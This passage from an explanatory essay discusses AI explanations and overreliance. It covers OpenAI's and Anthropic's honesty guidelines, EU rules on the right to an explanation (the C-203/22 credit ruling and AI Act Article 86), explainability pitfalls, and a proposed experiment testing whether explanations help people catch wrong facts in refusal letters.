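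Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. Explaining a diagnosis to someone who can't evaluate it is a difficult case, because making the reader more doubtful could protect them from a wrong answer or lead them to ignore a right one. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

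Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound arguments. Anthropic also accepts that people will depend on AI for some of their knowledge, as they depend on doctors or encyclopedias. For this to be healthy, their trust has to respond to how reliable the source is.

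That last condition, that people's trust responds to reliability, is close to what the release test measures, since people who meet it follow right answers more often than wrong ones. Honest explanations alone can't guarantee this, because an honest explanation can be a model's best argument for a wrong answer, and a lay person may find it as convincing as an argument for a right one. Developers who follow their own honesty rules can therefore still increase overreliance unless they also measure what readers do.

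### The legal right to an explanation

EU law requires explanations of some automated decisions. CERRE notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that other laws use terms such as "main parameters" or "reasons".

The EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR's requirement in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If disclosure could reveal trade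 secrets, the information must go to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

When CERRE published its report in 2023, the draft of the EU's AI Act contained no specific duty to explain individual outputs, but the final Act includes one in Article 86. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone who uses an app to check a photo of a mole has no such right, because no organisation has made a decision about them.

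A placebic explanation, such as "we refused your application because your score was too low", should fail the Court's standard because it doesn't explain how the company used the person's data. But a fluent explanation might satisfy a lawyer without helping the applicant. CERRE warns that transparency under the GDPR has sometimes turned into box-ticking, "disconnected from human cognitive realities". It recommends judging explanations by their audience and purpose, such as enabling people to contest decisions.

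### Explanations that do not improve accuracy

An applicant who was denied a loan may want an explanation even if it would not help anyone predict who will repay. The most practical reason is that the bank may have used a wrong fact. An applicant with limited background can still catch such an error, because they know their own income and address better than the bank does. An explanation that lists the personal facts behind a decision therefore gives them something they can check.

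People find it harder to work out what they would need to change, as the wine experiment in *Rules or Weights?* showed. A lender should therefore tell applicants directly which differences would have changed the result, in line with the Court's suggestion, instead of giving them a list of weights.

There is also a moral argument that giving people reasons for a decision that affects them respects the fact that the decision-maker owes them a justification, even if they don't understand every detail or win an appeal. This argument depends on the reasons being genuine. An empty reason shows little respect and may do harm if it satisfies someone who would otherwise have complained. In the experiment on removed comments, an empty reason made a human moderator seem less biased, but it did not have the same effect for an AI moderator.

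Explanations can have harmful effects that their designers neither planned nor expected. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl (2024) call these effects "explainability pitfalls" and distinguish them from dark patterns, which deliberately trick people. In one of their examples, both AI students and online workers trusted a robot's unlabelled numbers. A company that adds explanations only to comply with the law could cause such effects in good faith. Ehsan and Riedl recommend designing explanations that encourage people to reflect on what they read, not just accept it.

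Companies could test whether explanations help people contest decisions much as they test overreliance. They could send volunteers refusal letters based on the volunteers' own details, get one relevant fact wrong in half of the letters, and compare the effects of no explanation, a placebic explanation and a real one. A good explanation would lead more people to object when the facts are wrong, but few more to object when they are right. If the real explanation only made people feel fairly treated and they still missed the errors, the company would have met a formal duty without giving them a useful way to contest the decision.
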